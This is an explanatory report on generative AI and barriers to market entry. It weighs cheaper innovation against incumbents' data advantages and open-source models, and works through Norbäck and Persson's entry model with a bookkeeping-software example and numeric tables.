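# Generative AI and barriers to entry: cheaper innovation, concentrated data and open-source models

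## The argument and the terms it uses

Generative AI is software that produces text, computer code, images and other material after training on large collections of examples. Economists, lawyers and competition officials disagree about its effect on barriers to entry, the costs and disadvantages that make it hard for a new firm to start selling in a market. Some expect it to let more firms in, because it makes products cheaper to develop and launch. Others expect it to keep new firms out, because AI systems tend to work better with more data and established firms have more of it. Zeytoon-Nejad (2026) writes in *AI and the Economy* that AI could stimulate entrepreneurship, but that its economies of scale and data advantages could also concentrate markets among fewer firms.

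Suppose three people use AI coding tools to build bookkeeping software for small shops in a few weeks, and then try to sell it. The software reads receipts, sorts each payment into a tax category and answers questions about cash flow. Their main competitor has sold accounting software for ten years and holds the books of all its customers, which include millions of payments, each with the category that a bookkeeper finally settled on. That competitor is the incumbent, the firm already in the market, and it can use those records to make its own software sort payments more accurately. The founders are the entrant, and they start with no records.

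*Innovating with Generative AI* (2026) describes an inverted development curve, in which a product built on generative AI gives plausible answers almost at once but is much harder to make reliable. Most of the engineering goes into assembling data from the product's field, checking outputs and fitting the product into other systems. Founders using cheap tools therefore soon reach the point where the records they lack begin to matter.

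Their story mixes four claims that can be true or false separately:

- (a) the cost claim: generative AI lowers the cost of innovating, meaning the cost of developing and launching a new product;
- (b) the concentration claim: a few firms hold, or control access to, most of the data that is useful for a given purpose;
- (c) the deterrence claim: that concentration deters entry by more than lower costs invite it;
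- (d) the open-source claim: open-source machine learning makes up for the entrant's lack of data.

Even if generative AI makes innovation cheaper, it may not help entrants much, since incumbents can buy the same tools. Launching a product also doesn't guarantee its success. *Generative AI Fuels Solo Entrepreneurship, but Teams Still Lead at the Top* (2026) reports that barriers to launching have fallen, but that teams keep a lasting advantage among the best products. Concentrated data, meanwhile, may do no harm if entrants can manage without it.

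The deterrence claim is harder to test because it compares two amounts. A firm enters when the profit it expects to earn afterwards, V, is larger than its fixed cost of entry, F, which is what it must spend before it can sell anything. Generative AI lowers F. An incumbent's data lowers V, because competing against a better product forces the entrant to charge less or leaves it with fewer customers. Say the founders once faced an F of $500,000 and a V of $600,000, and AI cuts F to $100,000. If the incumbent's use of its records cuts V to $300,000, entering is $100,000 more attractive than before. If the records cut V to $80,000, the founders stay out, even though F has fallen. Evidence that only F or only V has fallen therefore can't show whether entry is deterred.

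### What counts as a barrier

Economists have never agreed on what a barrier to entry is. McAfee and Mialon (2004), in *Barriers to Entry in Antitrust Analysis*, trace the disagreement to Joe Bain and George Stigler. In 1956 Bain defined a barrier as any advantage that lets established firms keep prices above the competitive level for a long time without attracting new firms. By this definition, the need for a large plant or a lot of capital is a barrier. In 1968 Stigler counted only a cost that entrants must bear and that "is not borne by firms already in the industry", which excludes capital that the incumbent also had to raise. American courts have used both definitions. In 1984 a federal appeals court treated the large outlay needed to compete with the telephone company AT&T as a barrier. Two years later another appeals court applied Stigler's definition to health insurance and found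 no barrier.

The definition of a barrier to entry can determine whether data counts as one, even before anyone examines the evidence. The incumbent in the bookkeeping example began with no records, just as an entrant would. Manne, Morris and colleagues (2019) made this argument in *Comments of the International Center for Law & Economics*, addressed to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), one of the two American antitrust agencies. Using Stigler's definition, they saw no reason why data should cost an entrant more than it had cost the incumbent. They added that most successful internet companies started with little or no data. Under Bain's definition, the incumbent's ten years of records are a barrier if they let it raise prices without attracting competitors.

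But the assumption of equal cost is sometimes false. In *Access Barriers to Big Data*, Rubinfeld and Gal accept that many firms can collect the same data at once when it is public, or when one source will do as well as another, but they also describe cases where this fails. A firm may own the only point from which anyone can observe something. It may collect data as a by-product of a business that a newcomer would have to build first. Or the chance to collect the data may have passed, as with aerial photographs of a town before a flood. Data of this last kind is a barrier even by Stigler's strict test, because an entrant cannot get it at any price. The bookkeeping records are a less clear case. The founders could in principle gather their own, but they would have to win customers away from a product that already sorts payments better, which the incumbent perhaps never had to do.

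McAfee and Mialon also take time into account by separating an "economic" barrier, which is roughly Stigler's, from an "antitrust" barrier, a cost that delays entry and leaves society worse off than if the same entry had happened immediately. If the founders need eight years to catch up, their customers are worse off for those eight years, whether or not Stigler would have called the delay a barrier. A practical definition for generative AI therefore has to be fairly wide: a barrier to entry is a cost or disadvantage that a new firm bears and the established firm does not, or no longer does. The phrase "or no longer does" covers the money and time that the incumbent has already spent.

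Abbott (2026), in *AI, Antitrust, and the Mirage of Data Dominance*, would reserve the term "barrier to entry" for durable obstacles. He asks whether competitors can obtain, generate, license, replace or work around the data they need, and he thinks they usually can. One possible workaround is synthetic data, which consists of artificial records used in place of collected ones. *Taxonomizing Synthetic Data for Law* (2026) reports an argument by the legal scholars Gal and Lynskey that such records could enlarge datasets too small to be useful and so weaken the incumbent's head start. Only a test could show whether the founders' software would learn the same things from synthetic invoices as the incumbent's software learns from real ones.

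### Three kinds of data, two markets

Much of the disagreement comes from people using "data" to mean different things. Training data is the text, code, images and other material on which a model is first trained. Much of it is public, such as Common Crawl, an open collection of web pages that has been used to train many models. *Why generative AI can make creative destruction more creative but less destructive* (Norbäck and Persson, 2023) uses "operational data" for what firms collect through their regular activities, such as records of sales and production. Usage data is the part of operational data that records what people type, click, accept or reject when they use a product. It can feed a data feedback loop, often called a flywheel, in which more users provide more data, which improves the product and so attracts more users.

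In the bookkeeping example, the training data would include tax guides and accounting textbooks, which the founders can get about as easily as the incumbent. The ten years of books are operational data. Shopkeepers' corrections to the software's choice of category are usage data, and the founders start collecting their own as soon as they have a customer.

The argument also involves two kinds of market. In the model market, firms such as OpenAI and Google sell foundation models, which are large AI models, trained on broad data, on which many different products can be built. In an application market, firms sell products and services that use these models. The three founders with a bookkeeping idea are in an application market, which takes far less money to enter. *Will Open Source AI Shift Power from 'Big Tech'?* (Slater and Masiello, 2023) cites reports that OpenAI spent more than $100 million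 training GPT-4. Its example of a cheaper route is BLOOM, a language model that over 1,000 researchers built together in a year with a grant of computing time worth about €3 million, which is still more than the three founders could afford.

Whether data keeps entrants out can therefore differ between the market for models and the market for applications. A new model developer might find plenty of public text and still fail for lack of computing power rather than data. An application firm can start cheaply, and what it lacks depends on the industry. Abbott points out that data useful for consumer search may have little bearing on accounting. For AI in factories, he suggests, the key inputs may be the customer's own sensor readings, manuals and maintenance records. A customer can give those to an entrant as easily as to anyone else. Bookkeeping is an intermediate case. A shop that switches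 to the founders' software can bring its own ten years of books, but not the books of all the other shops, which give the incumbent its advantage.

The two markets are also connected. In *Promoting AI Innovation Through Competition*, Corrigan (2025) warns that large technology companies could use their control of computing power, training data, foundation models and distribution channels to decide which smaller firms succeed. If a model developer started selling bookkeeping software, the founders would be buying their main input from a competitor.

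### Degrees of openness

What an entrant can do with a model depends partly on how it obtains the model. Entrants usually pay for access over the internet, with their software sending requests to the developer's computers and receiving answers. The developer can change the terms or the model. Brookings' *From open internet to open intelligence* (2026) gives the example of OpenAI changing its access points for GPT-3.5, after which hundreds of applications faced costly migrations.

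An open-weight model is one whose developer lets anyone download and run its trained parameters, the numbers that determine its answers. Many people call such models open source, but the Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard definition of open-source software, has a stricter definition for AI. Users must be free to use, study, modify and share the system, so the developer must release the parameters, the complete code for training and running the system, and enough information about the training data for a skilled person to "build a substantially equivalent system". According to the Open Source Initiative's *Answers to Frequently Asked Questions*, volunteers tested existing models against the definition. Pythia, OLMo and T5 were among those that passed, while Meta's Llama 2, Grok, Phi-2 and Mixtral did not.

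| Form of access | What the entrant gets | What stays with the developer |
|---|---|---|
| Paid access over the internet | Answers to its requests | Parameters, code, data and control over changes |
| Open weights | Parameters to run and adapt | Training code, training data and often a full account of that data |
| Open-source AI (Open Source Initiative) | Parameters, code, detailed data information and the data that is free to share | Data that the developer cannot share |
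| Open source with all data | Everything used to build the model | Nothing |

The third row's name is disputed. Schneier on Security's *AI Industry is Trying to Subvert the Definition of “Open Source AI”* (2024) argues that training data is how a neural network gets programmed, so a definition that permits secret data makes no sense. The Open Source Initiative answers that requiring all the data would confine open-source AI to a tiny niche and exclude it from fields such as medicine, where the law forbids sharing records. It says a hospital could use a detailed description of the data to build a dataset with the same structure from its own patients. That is a fair answer for hospitals, but a start-up with no patients would have only the description.

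Open weights give an entrant less than open-source code does. The entrant can adapt the model to a task, but without the training code and data it cannot rebuild the model or find the source of a fault. Slater and Masiello note that firms building on Meta's LLaMA remain bound by the choices Meta made in training it, whereas a programmer with open-source code can change any line. Even an open model that nearly matches the best closed ones does not contain the incumbent's customer records, and the incumbent can download the same model and adapt it to ten years of its own accounts. In Norbäck and Persson's model of entry, the incumbent's data raises the barrier. They favor open-source initiatives because these cut the entrant's cost of using machine learning, and they treat access to the data as a separate policy. The entrant also needs computing power and customers, which the download does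 not provide. Economists call these complementary assets, meaning whatever a firm needs to profit from an invention besides the invention itself. Slater and Masiello expect businesses to form around services that supply such assets, and think those markets may become concentrated even where the models are free.

### Where the worry came from

On May 3, 2023, about five months after ChatGPT appeared, Lina Khan, then chair of the FTC, wrote in the New York Times that "a handful of powerful businesses control the necessary raw materials" for AI, naming cloud services, computing power and "vast stores of data". She compared the moment with the rise of the large internet platforms twenty years earlier and urged officials to act sooner this time (Bove, 2023, *Lina Khan says that decades-old lessons from IBM could guide the way*). She cited the antitrust cases against IBM and AT&T as models, crediting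 them with opening the way to new firms. The day after the essay came out, Britain's Competition and Markets Authority announced a review of the AI industry to examine whether its markets would stay competitive.

The dispute over data predates ChatGPT. Manne and colleagues were answering questions that the FTC had put to the public before its release, mostly with search engines and social networks in mind. Khan extended the concern to the inputs of AI. Her essay was mainly about what start-ups need to develop and deploy AI tools, so evidence that she was right about those inputs would not prove that the same concern applies to a bookkeeping firm's ledgers.

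### Kinds of evidence

Economic models can show whether an argument is consistent and whether an incumbent's data would deter entry under stated assumptions. They sometimes reveal unexpected effects, but they can't show how often the assumptions hold. Experiments come closer to measurement. Comparing the time or output of workers who are given AI tools with that of workers who aren't gives direct evidence on whether AI makes innovation cheaper, and training the same system on more or less data shows how much extra records improve it. However, these experiments don't measure how either effect changes firms' decisions to enter a market.

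Statistics on new firms since 2022 capture the decision to enter a market, but much else in the economy changed in the same years, and the counts include firms that will close within a year. Changes in the law make it easier to identify causes. When a government makes firms share data, or limits what they may collect, as the European Union did with its 2018 privacy regulation, researchers can compare entry before and after the change, or between places with and without the rule. Several of these changes came before generative AI, so they are evidence for or against the deterrence claim only by analogy.

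Company records, court findings and competition inquiries can reveal how much incumbents think their data is worth and what they do to keep it from others. But authorities tend to investigate markets where they already suspect a problem, so these cases are a poor guide to the average market. The most direct evidence on the open-source claim is usage data on open models, which shows whether firms adopt them and for what work. But download counts don't show whether a firm had its own data to adapt the model with.

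## A model of entry when the established firm holds the data

In the bookkeeping example, the fall in V, the profit the founders expected from entering, to $300,000 or $80,000 was an assumption. An economic model can derive V from the amount of data the incumbent holds, the share of it that the founders can use and the strength of the AI. Norbäck and Persson, economists at the Research Institute of Industrial Economics in Stockholm, published such a model in Small Business Economics. It has one incumbent and one possible entrant, and both apply machine learning to operational data to make their products worth more to buyers. Generative AI is a type of machine learning.

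The title of their article refers to creative destruction, the process in which new firms with better products displace old ones. They conclude that when the incumbent's data is mostly private, this process becomes more creative, because the firms that do try to enter choose more ambitious projects, and less destructive, because entry is less likely and even successful entrants seldom overtake the incumbent.

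### How the model works

The entrant first decides whether to pay F, which here is mainly the cost of learning to use machine learning. If it pays, it can use machine learning as effectively as the incumbent, which paid this cost long ago.

It then chooses one research project from a range between safe and modest and risky and valuable. If a project with probability ρ of succeeding does succeed, it adds b − βρ to what buyers will pay for the product. Norbäck and Persson illustrate this with b = 12 and β = 10, so a successful project adds 2 if it was certain to work, 7 if it had an even chance, and 11 if it had a one-in-ten chance. The bookkeeping founders might be choosing between a slightly better receipt scanner, which they can surely build, and software that files a shop's taxes unaided, which they would probably fail to build.

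In the third stage, a successful entrant and the incumbent each decide how much to sell, and prices fall as their total sales rise (Cournot competition). If the entrant's project has failed, the entrant leaves and the incumbent remains a monopolist.

| Symbol | Meaning | Value in the example below |
|---|---|---|
| Λ | Highest price anyone would pay for a plain product, minus the cost of making one unit | 15 |
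| d | Data the incumbent has from past business | 0 or 60 |
| γ | Share of that data the entrant can use | 0.25 or 0.75 |
| α | Strength of machine learning: what one unit of data adds to the price buyers will pay | 0.2 or 0.3 |
| b, β | Value of the boldest project, and how fast value falls as projects get safer | 12 and 10 |
| F | Fixed cost of entry | Compared with V |

The incumbent's stock of past data, d, raises what buyers will pay for its product by αd. The entrant has no past data, but it can use a share γ of the incumbent's, which adds γαd to what buyers will pay for the entrant's product. Both firms also learn from current sales, and each unit sold adds α. If α is 0.2, a stock of 60 units adds 12 to what buyers will pay for the incumbent's product, on top of the basic 15. The example is meant to show what happens when data gives the incumbent such a large advantage.

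### The entrant's choice of project

Norbäck and Persson solve the model backwards, starting with the final competition. Write q_I and q_E for the quantities that the incumbent and the entrant sell. Each firm expands until one more sale would no longer add to its profit, which gives two conditions:

Λ + αd − 2(1−α)q_I − q_E = 0

Λ + (b − βρ) + γαd − 2(1−α)q_E − q_I = 0

Solving them together gives the entrant's sales:

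q_E = [(1−2α)Λ + 2(1−α)(b − βρ) − αd(1 − 2(1−α)γ)] / [(1−2α)(3−2α)]

The competition reaches a stable outcome only if α is below one half. If its project succeeds, the entrant earns a profit of (1−α)q_E².

When it chooses a project, the entrant weighs that profit against the chance of earning it. A slightly safer project succeeds more often. But it is worth less to buyers, and the incumbent, facing a weaker rival, sells more and pushes the price down. To find the balance, collect the parts of the numerator that do not depend on ρ and call them A:

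A = (1−2α)Λ + 2(1−α)b − αd(1 − 2(1−α)γ)

The entrant then wants the largest possible value of ρ[A − 2(1−α)βρ]². Setting the derivative to zero shows that 2(1−α)βρ should equal one third of A, so the best success probability is

ρ* = (1/6β) × [Λ(1−2α)/(1−α) + 2b − αd(1 − 2(1−α)γ)/(1−α)]

Multiplying ρ* by the profit from success gives the expected profit before F, which is the V of the bookkeeping example:

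V = 2A³ / [27β(1−2α)²(3−2α)²]

V is therefore also the largest F the entrant would pay. Norbäck and Persson do not write V in this form, but it follows from their equations. Because A is cubed, a modest worsening of the entrant's position greatly reduces its incentive to enter. If A falls by a fifth, V falls by almost half.

### Weak and strong access

The incumbent's data appears in these formulas only through the term αd(1 − 2(1−α)γ), and whether more of it helps or harms the entrant depends on the sign of the bracket. An extra unit of data improves the entrant's product through the share it can use, and improves the incumbent's product by the full amount, which lets the incumbent sell more at the entrant's expense. The two effects cancel when

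γ = 1/(2(1−α))

Norbäck and Persson call a share above this threshold strong access and a share below it weak access. With α at 0.2 the threshold is 0.625, and with α at 0.3 it is about 0.71. So the entrant needs well over half of the incumbent's data before it gains from the incumbent having more, and the required share rises as the AI improves. (The article prints the inequality the wrong way round in several places and drops a factor of 1/6 from one derivative. Its definition of the two kinds of access and its formula for ρ* are correct.)

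Norbäck and Persson acknowledge that access is likely to be weak where no law requires data sharing. The bookkeeping founders would have only the books of shops that switch to them, which might be a few percent of what the incumbent holds. With access that weak, each addition to d lowers both V and ρ*, so entry pays less and an entrant that still tries picks a riskier project.

An entrant with weak access to data takes more risk because a modest improvement, even if it worked, would earn almost nothing against an incumbent with ten years of records. It therefore gives up little by accepting a lower chance of success in return for a product that could compete. With strong access, success with almost any project pays well, so the entrant takes less risk.

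A bold project does not necessarily make the entrant the market leader. It outsells the incumbent after success only if

b − βρ* > (1−γ)αd

The left side is the value of the entrant's innovation, and the right side is the incumbent's remaining data advantage. Under weak access, both grow with the quantity of data d, but the right side grows faster, so above some threshold the incumbent stays ahead even of a successful entrant. Under strong access, this threshold is higher.

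### A worked example

Norbäck and Persson chart the entrant's success probability, the value of its innovation, its market share and its profit relative to the incumbent's, but not the largest F the entrant would pay. The table gives that amount, calculated for this report from the formula for V with their values for Λ, b, β and γ. The values of d and α are illustrative, and the units are arbitrary.

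| α | d | γ | Chance of success | Value added by success | Sales after success, entrant / incumbent | Largest F |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0 | any | 0.59 | 6.1 | 12.1 / 1.8 | 68.3 |
| 0.2 | 60 | 0.25 (weak) | 0.44 | 7.6 | 9.0 / 11.3 | 28.2 |
| 0.2 | 60 | 0.75 (strong) | 0.64 | 5.6 | 13.1 / 8.7 | 87.2 |
| 0.3 | 0 | any | 0.60 | 6.0 | 15.0 / 0 | 94.5 |
| 0.3 | 60 | 0.25 (weak) | 0.26 | 9.4 | 7.7 / 18.1 | 11.0 |
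| 0.3 | 60 | 0.75 (strong) | 0.56 | 6.4 | 16.5 / 11.8 | 107.0 |

In the second row, A = 0.6 × 15 + 1.6 × 12 − 12 × 0.6 = 21, so the best success probability is 21/48, or about 0.44. An entrant that succeeds sells 9.0 units and earns 64.4, and multiplying this by the success probability gives about 28.2. The fourth row needs a correction because the formula would give the incumbent negative sales. The entrant does best there with ρ = 0.6, the safest project that still drives the incumbent out, and the largest F is 94.5 instead of the formula's 95.3.

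With α at 0.2, the incumbent's private data cuts the largest F from 68 to 28. If the entrant kept the project it would have chosen if the incumbent had no private data, V would be 26.0, so switching to a riskier project recovers only about 2 of the 42 it would otherwise lose. The entrant's behavior is correctly described as "more creative", but the change does little to offset its loss.

With strong access, the entrant would pay more to compete with an incumbent that holds 60 units of data and shares three quarters of them (87) than with one that holds no data (68). The shared data adds 9 to the entrant's own product and leaves the incumbent only 3 ahead, and the innovation more than makes up that gap. In this example, the entrant can overtake the incumbent if d is below about 105, compared with 49 under weak access.

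Better AI makes entry easier in some rows and harder in others. Raising α from 0.2 to 0.3 increases the largest F from 68 to 95 when the incumbent has no past data, because the entrant learns more from each sale and gains more from expanding. When the incumbent holds 60 units and shares a quarter, the same improvement lowers the largest F from 28 to 11, because stronger AI also gets more out of past records, most of which the entrant can't see. Predicting how better AI will affect entry therefore requires knowing how much data the incumbent has and how much of it is private.

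*Why Big Data Can Make Creative Destruction More Creative* (Norbäck and Persson 2023), the earlier working paper, charts α only up to about 0.25, so the lower half of the table lies slightly outside its range. The pattern already holds at 0.25, where the largest F is 79 without past data and 20 with weak access to 60 units. The charts also cover much larger stocks of data, up to d = 150. At that level, with α at 0.25 and weak access, the entrant's chance of success is below 5 percent and the venture is worth 0.04. This entrant is extremely creative by the paper's definition, but in practice nobody would finance it.

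### Sharing data or lowering the cost of entry

Norbäck and Persson compare two ways a government could help entrants. It could make established firms share more of their data, which raises γ, or it could lower F, for instance by teaching more people to program or by supporting open-source communities that give away software libraries and algorithms. They expect programming education to favor entrants, because established firms can more easily train their own staff.

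Sharing increases V, so more firms enter, and it makes successful entrants more likely to overtake the incumbent. But it also leads entrants to choose safer projects, and the value of the innovation falls by αd/3 for each unit increase in γ. Lowering F avoids this side effect because the entrant has already spent F when it chooses a project, so F does not appear in the formula for ρ*. Norbäck and Persson therefore argue that making operational data generally available "may be suboptimal" and that lowering F could be an alternative or a complement.

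Their point about incentives is right within the model, but the entrant's product gains more value from data than it loses in innovation. In the example with α at 0.2, raising γ from 0.25 to 0.75 reduces the value of a successful innovation from 7.6 to 5.6 and raises the value of the data in the entrant's product from 3 to 9. Buyers are therefore willing to pay 4 more for a successful entrant's product, even though its innovation is less ambitious. In general, each unit increase in γ lowers the value of the innovation by a third of αd and raises the value of the data by αd. The less ambitious project also succeeds more often, 64 percent of the time instead of 44.

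Consumer surplus, the difference between what buyers would have paid and what they do pay, is a broader measure. In this model it equals half the square of total sales. It is about 142 with no entrant. An entrant raises its expected value to 170 with weak access to the data and to 203 with strong access. Buyers in the example gain more from shared data than from bolder projects.

The case for either policy is weaker once the firms' profits are included, because the entrant's earnings come largely out of the incumbent's. Before subtracting F, entry raises the total for buyers and both firms by 41 under strong access and by less than 1 under weak access. If F is close to the figures in the table, entry brings society as a whole hardly any net gain. These totals leave out the benefit to later inventors who build on a breakthrough, which is one reason a government might care about ambitious projects.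 The totals would also be higher in both cases if the entrant took more risk than it chooses to, which supports Norbäck and Persson's concern that sharing leads it to take less.

A more serious objection to compulsory sharing is that the incumbent might respond by collecting less data. The model rules this out by holding the amount of past data d fixed. In the extreme case, the incumbent would stop collecting altogether and d would fall to 0. The entrant would still be better off than under weak access, but expected consumer surplus would drop to about 75, because no firm would have the data that made the products better. Changes in data law offer some evidence on the size of this response.

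### When a lower F is too small

Cutting F does not always bring in an entrant. Suppose F is 50. The entrant goes ahead without any cut in F if the incumbent has no past data, or if the entrant has strong access to 60 units. With weak access and α at 0.2, it would pay at most 28.2, so it stays out unless F falls. If open-source tools halve F to 25, it enters. With weak access and α at 0.3, it would pay at most 11, so halving F is not enough and F would have to fall by 78 percent. Halving F changes the decision in one of the table's six situations.

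If the incumbent's lead is large enough, an entrant would stay out even if machine learning cost nothing to learn. With α at 0.3 and weak access, V reaches zero when d is about 117. Beyond that, even the boldest project would sell nothing if it succeeded.

Generative AI is likely to raise α and lower F at the same time, and the two changes can work against each other. An entrant with weak access to 60 units and an F of 25 illustrates the deterrence claim. When α is 0.2, V is 28.2, so it enters. If better AI then raises α to 0.3 and cuts F to 15, V falls to 11.0 and the entrant stays out.

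### What the open-source result assumes

The model represents open source only as a lower F. The working paper of February 2023 has the same equations but doesn't discuss generative AI or open source. It describes F more generally, as the cost of getting access to machine learning and learning to use it. The published version adds a discussion of open-source communities and of Meta's LLaMA, which leaked in March 2023 and which outside developers had adapted in many ways within months. The claim that open source brings in entrants without making them cautious is therefore an interpretation of F. The equations don't show how an open-source model would reduce F, or by how much.

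In the published model the incumbent has already paid to learn machine learning, so open source saves money only for the entrant. But an open model that both firms can download might also raise α, the strength of machine learning, for both of them, and the table shows that a higher α hurts an entrant with weak access. Open source could therefore lower F and still leave such an entrant worse off.

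Public data could make entry easier. Norbäck and Persson set the amount of public data in their model to zero to focus on private data, although they note that chatbots rely mainly on public data. Public data that both firms use would increase Λ by the same amount for each. If there were as much public data as the incumbent has private data, 60 units, and it were equally useful, the largest F under weak access would rise from 28 to 68 with α at 0.2, and from 11 to 49 with α at 0.3. The entrant would benefit even though the incumbent got the same data, because both products would improve and the market would grow.

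Open models thus encourage entry, as public data does, if they mostly supply knowledge that would otherwise have to come from private records. They can discourage it, as a higher α can, if they mostly make private records more useful. Both effects might occur in bookkeeping. An open model can already apply the tax rules, which helps the founders, but it can also read ten years of old invoices, which only the incumbent has.

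The timing of the cost also affects the entrant's choice of project. Norbäck and Persson built their model on one in *Why Entrepreneurs Choose Risky R&D Projects* (Färnstrand Damsgaard, Hjertstrand and colleagues, 2017), which separates the cost of doing research from the cost of launching a product once the research has worked. Support for research leaves the choice unchanged, as a lower F does, but support for launching makes the entrant choose a safer project.

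*Fostering breakthrough entrepreneurship* (Färnstrand Damsgaard, Hjertstrand and colleagues, 2017), a summary for a general audience, uses two projects to explain why launch costs make entrants bolder. One project pays 20 half the time and nothing otherwise, and the other always pays 10. An incumbent that can launch for free is indifferent between them. An entrant that must pay 5 to launch expects 7.5 from the risky project, since it pays the 5 only when the project works, and 5 from the safe one. Removing the launch cost therefore makes the entrant more cautious. A research cost of 5 due before the outcome is known would not affect the ranking, because it would reduce the expected profit from both projects equally.

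AI coding tools and open models reduce both kinds of cost. They make it cheaper to learn machine learning and try out ideas, and cheaper to turn a working prototype into a product with a website, documentation and customer support. Only savings that come before an entrant chooses its project have no effect on how ambitious that project is. To the extent that generative AI makes launching cheaper, the model of Färnstrand Damsgaard and colleagues suggests that more firms will enter with less ambitious products. Norbäck and Persson object to data sharing because it has the same side effect.

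But safer projects aren't always worse for society. In the earlier model, the entrant's project is too safe when the incumbent loses more profit from entry than consumers gain, which happens when the two products are close substitutes. When the products differ enough, the entrant's project is already too risky from society's point of view. Norbäck and Persson's two products are close substitutes except for the value that data and innovation add, so their concern that entrants will be too cautious fits bookkeeping software better than a market where the entrant offers something quite different.

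The earlier work also has some evidence behind it. Färnstrand Damsgaard and colleagues compared patents from inventors who already owned a firm, and so could bring a product to market more cheaply, with patents from individual inventors who did not. A larger share of the individual inventors' patents were never cited, and a larger share were cited by many later patents, as the theory predicts if higher launch costs make inventors bolder. The two groups probably also differ in other ways, such as experience and access to money, and the comparison does not test whether an incumbent's data has the same effect.

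### Finance, acquisitions and the value of more data

Norbäck and Persson acknowledge several limits, including that their result on ambitious entrants holds only if those entrants can find the money. With α at 0.3 and weak access, the best project in the table fails about three times in four, and many founders could not survive such a failure or persuade a bank to back the project. Norbäck and Persson write that sufficiently good machine learning would block entry entirely if finance is scarce. They expect venture capital (investment in young firms in return for a share of ownership) to ease the problem. *Risky Business* (Norbäck, Persson and Tåg, 2025) describes conditions under which start-ups backed by venture capital choose riskier and potentially more rewarding strategies than independent ones. Finance also decides the outcome in *Big Data and Firm Dynamics* (Veldkamp, Farboodi and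 colleagues), where data builds up over time and small firms that use it well can overtake incumbents if they can pay for their early growth.

The model does not let the incumbent buy the entrant, though such acquisitions are common in technology markets. In the example, with α at 0.2 and weak access to 60 units, the incumbent earns about 228 alone in the market and 102 if a successful entrant joins, while that entrant earns 64. The incumbent would therefore gain from buying the entrant at any price below 126, even if it then shelved the product, and the entrant would gain from selling at any price above 64. At a price halfway between, the prospect of a sale would raise the project's expected value from 28 to about 42. Acquisitions could therefore encourage some of the firms that private data keeps out to enter, but without restoring competition. Norbäck and Persson argue that large firms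 often put the start-ups they buy to good use, and that a start-up must still be bold enough to be worth buying.

The assumption about data may matter most. Each extra unit adds the same α to what buyers will pay, however much data the incumbent already has. Norbäck and Persson cite Bajari and colleagues, who found that after a certain point, tracking more products no longer noticeably improved Amazon's predictions. They say that their results hold as long as the returns to data diminish only slightly, and that the effects would keep the same direction even if old data were less useful than new data. But the size of the effects would change a great deal. If the incumbent's data stopped helping after the first 20 units, an entrant with weak access and α at 0.2 would pay up to 52, compared with 28 if all 60 units counted.

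The rule that a failed entrant leaves also affects the figures, mainly where the incumbent has no data lead. In that case a failed entrant would still have a product as good as the incumbent's, and with α at 0.2 it could earn about 27 by staying. Norbäck and Persson justify its exit by assuming that it loses buyers' confidence when it fails, or that entering the market carries a further cost. Dropping the rule would raise the largest F in the rows without past data and barely change the rows with weak access, so the incumbent's data would appear to deter entry even more.

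### Predictions

Norbäck and Persson make several testable predictions. In industries where machine learning relies on proprietary data, successful entry should be rarer, but the entrants that succeed should have products that are more novel. Countries that protect proprietary data more strongly should have fewer but more productive entrants in industries that use machine learning heavily. Where many people take part in open-source communities, entrants in data-intensive industries should be more productive.

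The first two follow from weak access. The third is harder to derive, because F has no effect on an entrant's choice of project. It could still arise because a lower F changes the mix of markets that firms enter. Entry becomes worthwhile in markets where the incumbent's data lead had kept everyone out, and the entrants there have the boldest projects. The average entrant could then become more productive even though no firm had changed its project.

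Any test of the model also has to separate industries by the kind of data that matters in them. *Prompted to Start* (Bena, Bian and Giannetti, 2026) found 20 percent more start-up formation in industries more exposed to generative AI. But exposure measures the extent to which AI can do an industry's tasks, and the model predicts less entry only where the incumbents' private records are also large and valuable.

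## Models in which data builds up with use or is bought

Norbäck and Persson treat the incumbent's stock of past data as fixed before the entrant arrives. In most markets the stock keeps growing as people use the product, and this data feedback loop seems to favor whichever firm is already ahead. But data from another thousand shops would do little for bookkeeping software already trained on millions of payments but would improve the founders' software a lot. Old records also lose value as tax rules and suppliers change. Economists who have modeled the loop disagree about who benefits when data becomes more valuable.

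### Firms that learn from their customers

Hagiu and Wright (2023), in *Data-enabled learning, network effects, and competitive advantage*, model two firms that improve their products by learning from customers and that set prices in every period. They separate across-user learning, in which a firm pools data from different customers, from within-user learning, in which it learns about one customer from that customer's repeated use. For example, bookkeeping software learns from all shops that a payment to a power company is a utility bill, and from one shop that its owner files café receipts under client meetings.

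Their working paper, Hagiu and Wright (2020), *Data-enabled learning, network effects and competitive advantage*, gives the exact condition for entry. A product has a basic value, s, which buyers would get without any data, plus a learned value, f(n), which rises with the number of past periods n in which the firm made sales, up to some limit. Customers are alike, so the better offer wins all of them. The entrant wins now and in every later period if

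s_E − s_I ≥ Δ, where Δ = (1−δ) × Σ δ^j [f_I(n_I + j) − f_E(n_E + j)]

The sum runs over all future periods j = 0, 1, 2 and so on, and δ, which is below one, is the weight firms put on next period's money relative to this period's. Δ is a weighted average of the incumbent's future lead in learned value, with each firm's learned value calculated as if that firm won every period from now on.

Suppose each period of sales adds 1 to a product's value, up to a limit of 10, and δ is 0.9. The incumbent has had eight such periods and the entrant none. The entrant is 8 behind today, but Δ is only 3.8, because the incumbent has 2 left to gain and the entrant has 10. The entrant can therefore win if its basic product is better by 3.8. If it learned twice as much from each of its ten periods, perhaps through a better algorithm, Δ would fall to −2.0, and the entrant could win despite the incumbent's head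 start, even with a slightly worse basic product.

An entrant that wins this way loses money at first, however. Suppose its basic product is better by 5. In the first period customers still value the incumbent's product at 3 more, so the entrant must sell at 3 below cost. As it learns, it sells at 2 below cost and then at 1 below, bringing its losses to 6 per customer. It breaks even in the fourth period and eventually earns 7 per customer each period. In Hagiu and Wright's model, firms can always bear such losses, but a three-person bookkeeping startup may not be able to.

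Finance matters in the same way in *Big Data and Firm Dynamics* (2019), a model by Veldkamp, Farboodi and colleagues in which small firms can overtake large ones if they can pay for their early growth. Data helps firms choose better production techniques, and large firms learn faster because they do more business. The model has many firms, each too small to affect prices, so no incumbent cuts its price to keep a newcomer out. This makes overtaking look easier than it would be against a single dominant firm.

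In Hagiu and Wright's basic model, the firm that creates more value over time, counting what it has yet to learn, always wins, so an entrant that fails has not lost to an unfair advantage. This is no longer always true when the product improves while people are using it, as cloud software does, because each customer then benefits from choosing the firm that others choose. In the example, the entrant would need a lead of 3.4 if customers settled on whichever firm was better for them, and 4.0 if they all expected each other to stay with the incumbent. When customers expect this, the incumbent wins more often than is best for society. The distortion grows with how much the entrant still has to learn, provided that each extra period of sales teaches it no more than the one before.

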